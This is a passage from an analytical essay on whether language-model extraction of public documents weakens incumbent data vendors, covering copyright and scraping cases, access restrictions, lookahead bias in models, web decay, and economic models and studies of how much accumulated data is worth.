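Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains that Bibas took the memos' resemblance to headnotes, rather than to the judgments, as strong evidence of copying. A general model may still pose this risk, because it may have seen headnotes in its training data and repeat one almost word for word. An entrant would do well to keep records showing which judgment and instructions produced each summary. Using headnotes as an answer key to test a model is also risky, even if customers never see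 the test set, because the court ruled against Ross although customers never saw its memos.

The court stressed that Ross's system did not generate new text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning on systems that do. In June 2025 a California judge, William Alsup, took a more favourable view of generative AI, finding that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A firm that extracts records from copyrighted documents should therefore consider how it obtains its copies as well as how it uses them.

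### How owners close or price access

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs, known as crawlers, which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains whose text appears in large AI training datasets, including C4, a widely used collection of web pages. In a single year, new robots.txt rules put more than 5 per cent of C4's text fully off limits to AI crawlers, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. When websites' terms of service are also counted, 45 per cent of C4 carried restrictions.

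These figures cover the general web, where news sites and forums have good reason to object. Government sites that publish filings or judgments have less reason, so the closures matter more to firms that track news or prices than to firms that read annual reports.

Some owners have sued, with mixed results. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its case against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, finding that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. In May 2024 Alsup dismissed a similar suit by X. He reasoned that X was trying to use its terms to control copying of its users' posts, which would conflict with copyright law. That reasoning is in tension with *ProCD*. Collecting behind a login is riskier, because people usually accept a site's terms when they open an account. Shehbaz and Moreno-García collected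 the Aberdeen questionnaires through a logged-in session, and a company that did the same to build a product would have to check the site's terms first.

Later suits relied on other legal claims. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, mainly for breaking its user agreement. In October it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three data-collection firms for allegedly getting around technical protections to take Reddit posts from Google's search results. Google brought a similar claim against one of those firms, SerpApi, in December. If such claims succeed, a website owner could control access to text it holds no copyright in, such as its users' posts.

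Other owners have begun to charge. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It also began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers per page. At a hypothetical price of one cent a page, a million pages would cost $10,000, about twice what Scout would charge to extract one field from each. An entrant might still prefer this to the private deals that large companies sign, because it could buy only the pages it needs. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year under such a deal, which few start-ups could afford.

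Licences for professional material increasingly mention AI. In March 2024 the International Coalition of Library Consortia, which represents groups of libraries that buy subscriptions together, objected to clauses that publishers were adding to restrict AI tools. Under such a clause, a researcher may read an article but not give it to a model. Access for AI is also sold, though it is not cheap for everyone. Some vendors sell connectors that let AI systems query their databases on the vendors' terms. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would pay it an initial $10 million for access to its content.

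### Efforts to open the documents

Other institutions are making source documents easier to obtain and use. Harvard Law School's library scanned about 40 million pages of US court reports and put some 6.7 million cases online. The start-up Ravel Law paid for much of the scanning in return for temporary limits on commercial use, and LexisNexis later bought Ravel. The limits ended in 2024, so any entrant can now use the collection. The non-profit Free Law Project shares PACER documents that its users have already paid for, so later readers avoid the fee.

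The Supreme Court also expanded the legal material that is free of copyright in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). LexisNexis had written annotations for Georgia's official code under contract, but the Court held that they could not be copyrighted because their legal author was a body serving the state legislature. Westlaw's headnotes are protected by copyright because Thomson Reuters' employees write them for a private product.

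In medicine, the US National Institutes of Health requires researchers it funds to make articles accepted since July 2025 free to read on publication. The licence on a free article does not always permit bulk copying, so a firm that wants to mine the articles still has to check each licence.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets the owner of a connected device have its data passed to another company. A driver could send a car's data to a start-up, for instance. This weakens the advantage that a company like Motorq gets from its agreements with carmakers. But the start-up has to sign up drivers one at a time, and it may not use the data to build a competing car. Large platforms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers cannot receive data this way. Another EU law, the European Health Data Space, will let researchers and companies apply to study health records in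 secure systems. Most of these rules are due to take effect in 2029.

### Synthetic data as a substitute

An entrant without access to documents could try to generate artificial ones. Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argued in a 2024 law review article that such synthetic data would upset established competitive advantages. They classified it by how much collected data it needs. Some methods alter existing records, others expand a small collection, and simulations may use no collected data directly. An incumbent's archive should matter less when entrants can use methods that need little collected data.

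Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes reply in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that the result depends at least as much on assumptions about the real world. A simulation of a game or of falling objects can be accurate with almost no collected data because the rules are known. Where the rules are unknown, generated data can mislead. Amazon once trained a hiring program on past applications, which came mostly from men, and the program marked women down. Adding artificial applications from women would help only if the people generating them knew what a strong application from a woman looked like, which they could not learn from Amazon's own records.

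Altered records are made from originals, so they depend on the holder's consent. Altering them also makes them less accurate and may not protect the people in them. Netflix released an anonymized set of customers' film ratings, and researchers identified some of the customers.

Synthetic documents are of limited use in a vertical dataset, mainly because customers buy facts. A program can invent a realistic 10-K, but it cannot generate the pension charge that UPS reported for 2007. Synthetic documents are more useful for training and testing an extraction system, though such tests can overstate a model's accuracy, as the near-perfect score on invented patient letters shows. Synthetic data mostly reduces the need for real training examples, a barrier that general models had already lowered.

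## Records that cannot be collected again

Text generated by a model cannot supply a price or a loan default that nobody recorded, and this is a common argument that established data firms are safe. After shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which owns LexisNexis, fell in February 2026, Morningstar's *Software Stocks* argued that the companies' legal databases took decades to build and depend on both public and privately held information, although it ranked switching costs first among their protections. Those decades of work matter less now because a model can repeat much of the reading in weeks, but an entrant still cannot collect documents that are no longer available.

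### What a newcomer can still collect

Most of the history in legal and company databases can still be collected from other sources. Harvard's scans cover millions of older US judgments. The SEC's online collection begins in the 1990s and keeps each report as the company filed it, with the date. Corrections are filed separately, so an entrant can find both the figures that IBM first reported for 2019 and the restated ones. Compustat's annual figures start in 1950. An entrant could match the first four decades by finding paper reports in libraries and scanning them, but this would be slow and expensive.

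Listings are harder to collect again, because their owners have little reason to leave them online. If the Aberdeen property site removes a seller's questionnaire once the house sells, only someone who downloaded it in time can know what heating system the seller declared. Public collections of transcripts from earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions, are incomplete. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, started from 8,903 notices in which US companies told investors not to rely on earlier accounts. They could use only 109, mostly because the public collections had no transcript from the company in the year before. Some of those companies may never have held calls.

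Other records exist only because somebody chose to send them. Hedge funds report their returns to databases such as Lipper voluntarily, mainly for recognition. *Entropy Analysis of Financial Time Series* (2018) uses Lipper data on 1,903 funds, 753 of which closed during the period it covers. A newcomer that asked today's managers for their past returns could reach at most the other 1,150, and the average return would probably be too high because the closed funds would be missing.

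Outcomes take the longest to collect. A lender that made 20-year loans in 2006 saw which borrowers stopped paying in the financial crisis, and a lender that opens in 2026 will wait years to learn as much about its own customers. Some of this history is public, because the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish payment records for millions of home loans made since about 2000, and bond defaults are usually public. But a competitor to S&P's credit ratings cannot issue ratings from before the defaults. It could have a model rate the companies of 1998 from their old filings, but those ratings might benefit from hindsight.

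### Figures as they stood on the day

Hindsight in the data alone can distort a test of an investment rule. Suppose an investor tests a rule of buying shares each March in companies whose profit grew by more than 10 per cent. In February 2020 a company reports a profit of $112 million, up from $100 million. In November it finds an error and corrects the figure to $95 million, and its shares fall by a third. Anyone following the rule in March 2020 would have bought the shares and taken the loss. But a database that stores only the corrected figure shows a fall in profit, so the test leaves the company out. The rule looks better than it was because the test used a figure that nobody had in March.

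A point-in-time record, such as S&P's Snapshot, avoids this by keeping both figures. Efe and colleagues likewise used the values that companies originally reported. In 98 of their 109 cases, the managers on the call presented results that the company later corrected.

The list of companies also needs dates showing when each one belonged to the index. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) tested an investment strategy over nine years on an index of smaller Indian companies. The strategy returned 26.17 per cent a year on the 252 companies now in the index and 21.23 per cent a year on all 1,437 that had belonged to it during those years. At those rates, 100 rupees would have grown to about 810 with today's members and about 566 with all of them.

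Established vendors did not always keep such records. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) reported that standard databases, including Bloomberg, Reuters and Datastream, did not record past changes in index membership. An old firm therefore may not have a usable history, because someone had to save each version before customers asked for it.

Some users rely on a partial fix. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a paper on automated investing, assumes that traders cannot use a company's figures until 60 days after the reporting period ends. The delay keeps a test from using figures too early, but it does not recover an original figure that a vendor has overwritten.

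For US companies, an entrant can recover the originals from the dated filings. Web pages are much harder to date. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) looked for evidence that was online before each of 2,513 claims was made, and for 54 per cent of them it found nothing that it could date early enough. The true share of claims without earlier evidence is probably lower, because some of the undated pages must have been online in time. Web archives helped little, because a copy saved after the claim does not show when the page first appeared.

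### Models trained on later text

A language model can introduce the same fault during extraction even when every document is original and correctly dated. Its training text includes newspapers and web pages written after the document, so its answers may reflect later events. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist then, appeared in 6.8 per cent of the answers. They also had a model pick the winners of close US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when the margin was between 0.5 and 2 per cent, although such results are almost impossible to predict beforehand.

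Telling the model not to use later information did not stop the leak. Removing names did not reliably help either, because a model could still identify 70 per cent of the companies from passages of their calls. When Efe and colleagues masked the names, a model released in 2026 still gave the exact stock market code for 66 per cent of the calls. They also asked the model which companies would have to correct their accounts, and scored how often it ranked such a company above a similar one that had made no correction. It scored 0.665 with the full transcript and 0.651 with only the company's name and the date, where guessing would score 0.5. The sample is too small to rule out that the transcript helps.

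The risk that a model's later knowledge will affect its answer depends on the field. Later knowledge has little effect when the model copies last year's revenue from a table, and a program can check the number against the page. A field such as "main risks" requires the model to choose what to include. Requiring every answer to quote the document would catch an answer of "COVID-19" for a 2019 call. But the model might still choose a sentence about supply chains over ten others because its training text covered the shortages that followed.

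Estimates of the effect vary. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests whether a model's forecasts are more accurate where the model seems to recall the outcome. According to a conference *Discussion* of the work, a one standard deviation rise in recall made forecasts of share returns from news about 32 per cent more predictive, with no significant effect for events after the model's training ended. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) trained models only on text available at the time and judged the bias relatively modest. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) estimated that at least 54 per cent of the ability to predict returns from news remains without knowledge of later events.

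Sorting news by topic resembles data extraction more than forecasting does. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) concluded that the bias was also modest in this task, partly because a model without knowledge of later events agreed with the main model on about 75 per cent of topics. The disagreement on the rest could come from hindsight or from one model being weaker.

Models with a fixed cut-off year avoid the problem. *DatedGPT* (2026) offers 12 of them, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), far fewer than commercial models have, so they would probably read a complicated filing less well. Incumbents' old judgments therefore keep some value even where anyone can now extract the old figures. An analyst who classified a company's risks in 1998 could not have been influenced by the crisis of 2008,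 but an entrant who classifies them with a current model cannot rule out that influence.

### How quickly public sources disappear

For *When Online Content Disappears* (May 2024), Pew Research Center checked in October 2023 whether just under a million web pages, saved between 2013 and 2023 by the free web archive Common Crawl, were still online. Of the pages from 2013, 38 per cent were gone, as were about one in five of those from 2021. Pew counted a page as lost only if the server returned one of nine error codes, so a page whose content had changed completely still counted as available.

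*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test that also covers changed pages. It uses an archive of German university websites collected in 26 rounds since 2012. On 3 August 2026, the researchers tried to download a sample of the archived documents from the live web and retrieved 36 per cent of the web pages and 40 per cent of the PDFs. They retrieved 19 per cent of the web pages saved in February 2013 and 75 per cent of those saved in June 2025, 14 months before the test. Fewer than one in ten of all the sampled pages still had text close to the archived version. Some downloads failed because sites now block automated downloads, so those pages may still exist.

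Pages that disappear from the live web may also survive in archives. Pew could test the missing pages only because Common Crawl had saved them, and anyone can download that archive. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) found copies of 680 of 824 closed research repositories in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, though these copies may not include the papers the repositories held. Other pages have moved to new addresses. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) describes a study in which 23 to 53 per cent of the web addresses in computer science papers had stopped working, but a partly manual search cut the share of missing pages to 3 per cent.

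Government sites, which matter more for vertical datasets, do better. Pew found that 6 per cent of the links on them were dead. City governments, which often hold building permits and inspection records, had the highest share of pages with broken links.

Web archives are becoming less complete. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted news sites whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one program linked to the Archive. They found 241 in January 2026 and 382 in May, of which 342 were local. Part of the rise reflects a wider search, which added another of the Archive's programs and manual checks of some sites. The count also includes blocks on programs that the Archive says it does not use, so some blocks may have no effect. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive, although none had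 confirmed to the reporters that this had happened.

The Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would not always follow robots.txt, but heise's *Fighting AI training* reports that it appears to respect the new blocks, such as those at El País and Le Monde. The Archive also limits bulk downloads, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. An entrant would therefore struggle to rebuild ten years of local news from the Archive, which makes a collection that a vendor saved at the time more valuable.

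### How quickly old records lose value

A record that nobody can replace may still be worth little, because words and categories change. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. Accounting rules change too. Since 2019 listed US companies have had to put most leases on their balance sheets, so a retailer's liabilities for 2015 and 2020 are not directly comparable.

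Some data come from episodes that do not repeat, and a model that learned from one may be of little use in other years. One of Efe and colleagues' models predicted corrections from the words used in the calls and scored 0.628. When they removed cases linked to special-purpose acquisition companies, which are shells that list on the stock market to buy a private business, the score fell to 0.562, no longer clearly better than chance. Many of those corrections dated from 2021, around the time of a single SEC staff statement on how to account for warrants, a kind of right to buy shares.

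A simple calculation shows how much such losses could matter. Suppose that each record loses a share d of its value every year, and that an endless archive has gained the same number of records each year. A record from k years ago is then worth (1 − d)ᵏ of a new one, and the latest n years hold this share of the archive's total value:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If records lose 20 per cent a year, the latest five years hold 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or about two-thirds of the total.

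| Value lost each year | Share held by latest 5 years | Share held by latest 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 92% | 99% |

An entrant that collects new records as fast as the incumbent reaches these shares after five and ten years. It gets there sooner if it can also rebuild the part of the archive that is still publicly available. If that part makes up half of the archive's value, the entrant starts with 50 per cent and, at a 20 per cent annual loss, has about 84 per cent after five years. It can also save records the incumbent never kept, such as a dated copy of every page it reads, and will have the longer history of those records.

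Datasets must lose value at widely different rates, and nobody has measured the rate for most of them. A list of company contacts may go stale within months, while a court judgment from 1950 can still decide a case. Extra years of data can also bring diminishing gains, as they do for Amazon's sales forecasts.

The calculation also treats all years alike. Borrowers behave differently when unemployment is high, so a lender's records from 2008 to 2010 may be worth more than its records from the calmer years of 2015 to 2019. The recession records may also gain value when another recession looks likely. An entrant that starts collecting now would have to buy such records or wait for the next recession.

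## How much accumulated data is worth to the firm that holds it

An archive's value depends on how much each additional record improves the product and how quickly records become outdated. A legal search service may improve a great deal with its first thousand customers and very little with the next thousand, in which case an entrant can nearly match a much larger incumbent. If each additional customer keeps improving the service, the entrant may never catch up. Hagiu and Wright built a model that quantifies this difference. Researchers have used Amazon's forecasts and records from several search engines to measure how quickly the gains shrink.

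### Two firms that learn from their customers

In the basic model, an incumbent and an entrant sell competing products over many periods, such as years. All customers are alike and each buys one product per period, so the firm with the better offer gets the whole market. A product's value to customers is what it would be worth without any customer data plus what the firm has added by learning from past customers. At some point, more data no longer improves the product.

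A firm that wins customers this year has a better product next year, which makes it easier to win again. Both firms therefore have a reason to sell below cost early on. Hagiu and Wright work backwards from the point at which both firms have learned all they can, and find that the same firm wins in every period. The entrant wins if:

s_E − s_I ≥ Δ

Here s_E and s_I are the values of the entrant's and the incumbent's products without any learning, and Δ is the advantage that the incumbent gets from data. Grouping the terms by firm gives Δ = L_I − L_E, where each firm's L is:

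L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + … + δ^(M − N) f(M)] + δ^(M − N + 1) f(M)

- N is the number of periods in which the firm has already served the market.
- f(N) is the value that learning from those periods adds to the product, for each customer in each period.
- M is the number of periods after which learning stops, so f(M) is the most that learning can add.
- δ is the discount factor, or what a dollar in the next period is worth today. If δ is 0.9, it is worth 90 cents.

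L is a weighted average of the value that learning adds now and in every later period if the firm keeps winning, with less weight on later periods. It therefore includes what an entrant with no data would learn. Each firm has its own N, M and f, so the formula also covers an entrant that learns faster than the incumbent or can eventually learn more.

Suppose learning adds one unit of value per period up to a maximum of 10, and δ is 0.9. An incumbent that has already reached 10 has an L of 10. An entrant with no data has an L of 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.86. The difference, Δ, is about 4.14. If one unit is worth $1,000 a year to a subscriber, the entrant wins only if its product is otherwise worth at least $4,140 a year more than the incumbent's.

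The entrant can win even if its product is worse at first. If its basic product is five units better but the incumbent has ten units of learning, customers initially value the incumbent's product five units more. The entrant then has to charge five units below cost in the first year, four in the second and so on, losing 15 units on each customer before its price reaches cost in the sixth year. The model assumes that the entrant can fund these losses. A start-up whose investors give up after three years would lose a contest that it should win according to the formula.

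The speed of learning also matters. If the same ten steps take ten months instead of ten years, and the monthly discount factor is 0.99, Δ falls to about 0.53. A lead that an entrant can match with a few months of customers' searches is therefore worth much less than one that depends on loans that take years to repay.

### A head start from extraction

In Hagiu and Wright's model, N is the number of past customers. Treating records extracted from documents as a head start in N extends the model. This is reasonable where both kinds of data improve the same thing. For example, a legal search service can find the important judgments by tracking which ones lawyers open or by extracting the citations between judgments. The extension fits badly where only customers can supply the information, such as which alerts they ignore.

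If the entrant learns as much by extracting data from public documents as it would have from five periods of customers, its L rises to about 8.69 and Δ falls from 4.14 to 1.31. If the incumbent also runs a model over its private archive, and this raises the value of its learning from 10 to 15 while the entrant's maximum stays at 10, Δ then rises to 6.31.

| Situation | Incumbent's learning | Entrant's learning at the start | Most the entrant can learn | Δ | Incumbent's profit per customer each period |
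|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extraction | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.14 | 10 |
| Entrant extracts public documents | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.31 | 5 |
| Incumbent also extracts its archive | 15 | 5 | 10 | 6.31 | 10 |
| Entrant can learn the archive's contents from customers | 15 | 5 | 15 | 4.14 | 10 |

An entrant whose basic product is two units better than the incumbent's would lose without extraction and win with it, but would lose again once the incumbent used its archive.

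The last column shows profits when the two firms' basic products are equally good. In that case, the incumbent keeps every customer in all four situations and can charge its cost plus its current lead in learning. The entrant's head start halves the incumbent's profit even though the entrant sells nothing, and customers gain the difference through lower prices. If the incumbent uses its archive, its profit returns to the old level, and it is safer than before extraction because the entrant can no longer fully catch up.

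If the entrant can eventually learn everything in the archive from its own customers, Δ returns to 4.14. Δ therefore depends heavily on whether new customers could reveal the same information. A new legal search service can observe lawyers' preferences in search results within months, but a new lender cannot learn from its own customers how borrowers behaved in the financial crisis of 2008.

A better general model does not change Δ if it adds the same value to both firms' products, because the two gains cancel. For example, if LexisNexis and a start-up both use the same model to write better summaries, neither gains on the other. But Δ does change if the model replaces some of the learning. If a general model already provides half of what either firm would have learned from its customers, each step of learning is worth half as much, and Δ in the first situation halves to 2.07.

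Hagiu and Wright also find that requiring the incumbent to share its data can hurt customers. An entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to sell below cost now, so the incumbent can charge more in the meantime. By the same reasoning, an entrant that expects extraction to become much cheaper next year might put off competing for customers until then.

These results assume that a firm pools what it learns from its customers. When a product learns only from each customer's own use, the same formula determines which firm wins, but the winner earns less. A law firm that gives an entrant some of its work improves the service the entrant can offer it. This gives the law firm a better alternative to the incumbent in later years, so the incumbent has to offer a lower price to keep its business. With pooled learning, one law firm's choice makes almost no difference to what either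 supplier knows.

Products that learn in both ways can favour the incumbent more strongly. A customer that expects to become tied to a supplier wants one that will also learn from many other customers, so it chooses the supplier it expects them to choose. An incumbent can then keep the market because customers expect it to, even when an entrant would create more value.

### The shape of the learning curve

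Products differ in how long they keep learning from data. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, contrast steady learning up to a maximum with the smart thermostat, which quickly works out a household's preferred temperatures and then has little left to learn. Nest, which made the first one, now faces strong competition. At the other extreme are products that must handle rare situations, such as a self-driving car in a dust storm. Driver-assistance software may need only a moderate amount of driving data to be right 90 per cent of the time, but most of the economic value lies between 90 and 99.99 per cent, and collecting the data for that range takes far longer.

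The table below applies the formula to both extremes, with the same discount factor and maximum of 10. In the quick case, learning adds five units in each of the first two periods. In the late case, it adds nothing until the firm has served the market for ten periods, then adds all ten units at once.

| Learning curve | Δ with no head start | Δ with a head start of five periods | Incumbent's profit per customer after the head start |
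|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 4.14 | 1.31 | 5 |
| Late | 6.51 | 4.10 | 10 |

The same head start for an entrant removes the incumbent's whole advantage when learning is quick, but leaves the incumbent's profit unchanged when most of the data's value comes late. An extracted dataset half as complete as the incumbent's may therefore be enough for recent revenue figures but worth little as a bankruptcy history. When value comes late, an entrant's position can also change suddenly, because the last few records may be worth more than all the earlier ones.

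### Amazon's sales forecasts

The learning curve for a real product is hard to measure, because firms with more data usually also have better engineers and better-known brands. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied the weekly sales forecasts that Amazon uses to order stock, so they could compare products within one company. They had five years of forecasts and actual sales for 36 product lines. They counted a forecast as a big miss if it was off by more than a set percentage, chosen so that 30 per cent of forecasts were big misses. They tested whether big misses were rarer for products with a longer sales history and for those in larger categories.

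Longer product histories improved Amazon's forecasts, and most of the gain came early. Across about 497,000 electronics forecasts, a long history lowered the chance of a large error by about 35 percentage points in a calculation that ignored the general improvement in Amazon's methods, and by about 10 points in one that allowed for it. The true effect probably lies between the two, because products' histories grew longer in the same years that the methods improved.

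Adding more products to a category barely improved Amazon's forecasts, except in new lines with only a few thousand products. In some calculations it made the forecasts slightly worse. Amazon's forecasters did not use all their data for training, and often saw additional products as an engineering problem rather than a way to improve the model.

Statistical theory predicts diminishing gains of this kind. In the forecasting model that Bajari and colleagues use as a benchmark, the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/√N, where T is the length of the history and N here is the number of products. Extending the history from one year to four halves the error that comes from its limited length, and halving that error again takes another 12 years.

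Amazon benefits from evidence that large collections of data give big firms little advantage, and all four researchers worked for it, Bajari as chief economist, Suzuki as an employee, and the other two as contractors. But they also report that longer data histories help, which suits Amazon less and agrees with the theory.

In a financial database, the years of accounts for one company correspond to a product's sales history, and the number of companies corresponds to the number of products. The Amazon results suggest that a start-up forecasting one company's revenue would gain more from additional years of that company's accounts than from data on thousands of other companies. However, many subscribers buy the facts themselves. An analyst who needs the accounts that UPS filed for 2007 gets nothing from perfect records of 10,000 other companies. Diminishing returns limit what a model can learn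 from more data, but they are much weaker evidence about the value of covering one more company that a customer wants to look up.

### Searches and clicks

Search engines, like legal search services, learn from what users click. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated how much this helps Microsoft's Bing. For one year, they tracked 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered on Bing the year before. They measured quality by click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

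Allcott and colleagues tracked each search term as its searches built up. Comparing common terms with rare ones would mislead, because common ones such as "facebook.com" are also easier to answer. The team counted only changes in clicks that came from a change in the top result, since people who search for a news event late may already know the story and so click less.

The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling added about half a percentage point. If Bing had Google's data as well as its own, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. The estimate comes from new search terms, and the economists acknowledge that extending it to popular ones requires strong assumptions. Microsoft supplied the data, three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had advised Google in litigation.

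Even when more data improves a product, the improvement may not win customers. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants who had switched from Google. These people rated the results worse, but Bing's share of users fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect or a fall of 9 points. When the team simulated giving Google's search data to Bing, Google's market share stayed at 88.9 per cent, mainly because most Google users would never see the improvement. Trying Bing had a larger effect, as a third of the Google users who accepted money to switch for two weeks kept using Bing afterwards when they had a free choice.

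Law firms and banks pay for their databases and often test several before signing, so they are more likely than search users to notice better results. But a firm that has used one supplier for 20 years may know as little about a newcomer's quality as Google users knew about Bing's.

### How quickly a smaller firm can catch up

In an experiment in China, a smaller firm partly recovered after losing access to a leader's data. For *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) worked with a technology company whose app suggests searches as people type. The company mixed its own suggestions with others bought from a leading search engine. In a 108-day experiment in 2021, it randomly divided about 2.39 million users into two groups and removed the search engine's suggestions for one of them.

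The group without the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6 per cent less often. The effect on the search results was smaller. The team estimated that a 10 per cent fall in clicks on suggestions lowers clicks on the top result by 1.85 per cent, so losing the leader's suggestions would reduce clicks on the top result by about 0.9 per cent. Heavy users reacted more than light users.

The loss also shrank over time, from between 8.1 and 9 per cent in the first three weeks to between 3.6 and 4.5 per cent in the last few. Lei and colleagues argue that the company's own suggestions improved as it collected data on them. The loss was smaller for terms that the same person had searched before or that other users had searched often, which fits both kinds of learning in Hagiu and Wright's model. The team also checked whether people had got used to worse suggestions, which seems unlikely because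 the loss also shrank among people using the search bar for the first time.

The result suggests that relying on an incumbent can limit what a company learns. While the company showed the leader's suggestions, it learned less about its own from users' clicks. A legal start-up that licenses both judgments and search results from LexisNexis might face the same problem, and could learn more by licensing only the judgments.

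However, the Chinese company was much larger than a typical entrant. Its search suggestions had about 100 million monthly users, and it recovered in 16 weeks by learning from a group of about 1.2 million people. If the speed of learning depended only on the number of users, a product with 10,000 users would need about 120 times as long, or 37 years. A specialised service would probably learn faster than that because its customers ask about a narrower range of things, but it might still need more than a few months to recover.

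### Where more data keeps helping

Other research on search engines finds larger benefits from data. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 searches using 12 amounts of past data, from 0.1 per cent of its data to all of it. Nearly 600 people rated a sample of the results on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

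For popular searches, Cliqz did as well with 20 per cent of its data as with all of it, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare searches, its results were much worse and kept improving as it used more data, up to all it had. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare searches than for popular ones. Rare searches, which people entered about once a week in the data, made up 74 per cent of the traffic. An entrant could therefore match the leader on popular searches and still give worse results for most searches.

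The figure of 74 per cent partly reflects the small number of people in the sample. A search that only one person in the sample made in a week may have been common on Google. Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7 per cent of Bing searches were for terms that users entered fewer than 100 times in a year. The experiment also cannot show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data, since Cliqz's algorithm or index of web pages may also have been weaker.

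The studies of Bing and Cliqz are easier to reconcile if each doubling of data brings a similar gain. Google has roughly eight times Bing's share of the US desktop market, which is three doublings. At half a point each, they would add about 1.5 points to the click-through rate, close to the 1.3 that Allcott and colleagues estimate. An engine with a thousandth of Google's data is ten doublings behind, or about five points. The early doublings require few additional searches, since going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes only 1,000 more. An entrant can therefore close much of the gap quickly, but each further doubling takes twice as many new searches as the one before.

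Growth alone does not close the rest of the gap on such a curve. If the incumbent always has ten times as many customers, it gets about ten times as much new data, and its lead in quality stays the same. To close the gap, an entrant needs another source of data, a better method or a larger share of new customers. Extraction is one such source where public documents contain what the entrant would otherwise have learned from customers.

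Counting only customers may also understate the incumbent's lead. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) used search data from Yahoo! and found that a search engine learned more efficiently from its users as a group when it had more data on each of them. An incumbent that has tracked the same analysts for ten years may therefore learn more from each new search than an entrant would.

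### Specialised fields and rare cases

A tenfold advantage in data can make little difference to a medical estimate. Flatiron's prostate cancer dataset covers 374,000 patients. Suppose an entrant has records of 37,400, and both firms want to estimate a five-year survival rate that is really 50 per cent. Flatiron's margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points and the entrant's about 0.5, a difference that would rarely affect a decision.

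Suppose a researcher asks only about patients with a genetic change found in one in 10,000. Flatiron would have about 37 of them and could estimate the rate only to within about 16 points. The entrant would have about four, too few for a useful estimate. Flatiron's additional records are therefore worth a great deal for this question, although they are worth almost nothing for questions about the average patient. Drug companies developing treatments for small groups of patients are likely to pay for those records.

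Rare cases are less of an obstacle when the documents are public and a model can read them. Cliqz needed records of past clicks because its software could not judge well whether a page answered an unusual question. A current language model can read an obscure court judgment and compare it with a lawyer's question even if nobody has searched for it before. The estimates of what click records are worth to a search engine use data from early 2023 or before, so they probably overstate how much an entrant needs such records today. But better reading does not increase the number of patients or bankruptcies in a dataset.

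The range of facts about each person matters as well as the number of people. Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Economies of scope in data aggregation*, predicted health outcomes from health data, adding kinds of information step by step. Each 1 per cent increase in the number of variables improved accuracy by 0.087 to 0.132 per cent. If that rate held, doubling the number of variables would improve accuracy by about 6 to 10 per cent. This suggests extraction is valuable, because it can turn a doctor's notes into dozens of new variables at little extra cost. A hospital can do this with its own patients' notes, whereas an entrant needs permission to use the notes and link them to other records.

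Professional products also get slower and weaker feedback than search engines. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, gives credit scoring as an example of a product whose use reveals little about its quality, or reveals it only slowly. A click shows within seconds whether a search result was useful, but a loan may take years to go bad. Firms in such fields often have to ask customers for comments or pay people to review the product's answers. An incumbent with many customers may therefore learn less from them than its size suggests, although an entrant will learn slowly too.

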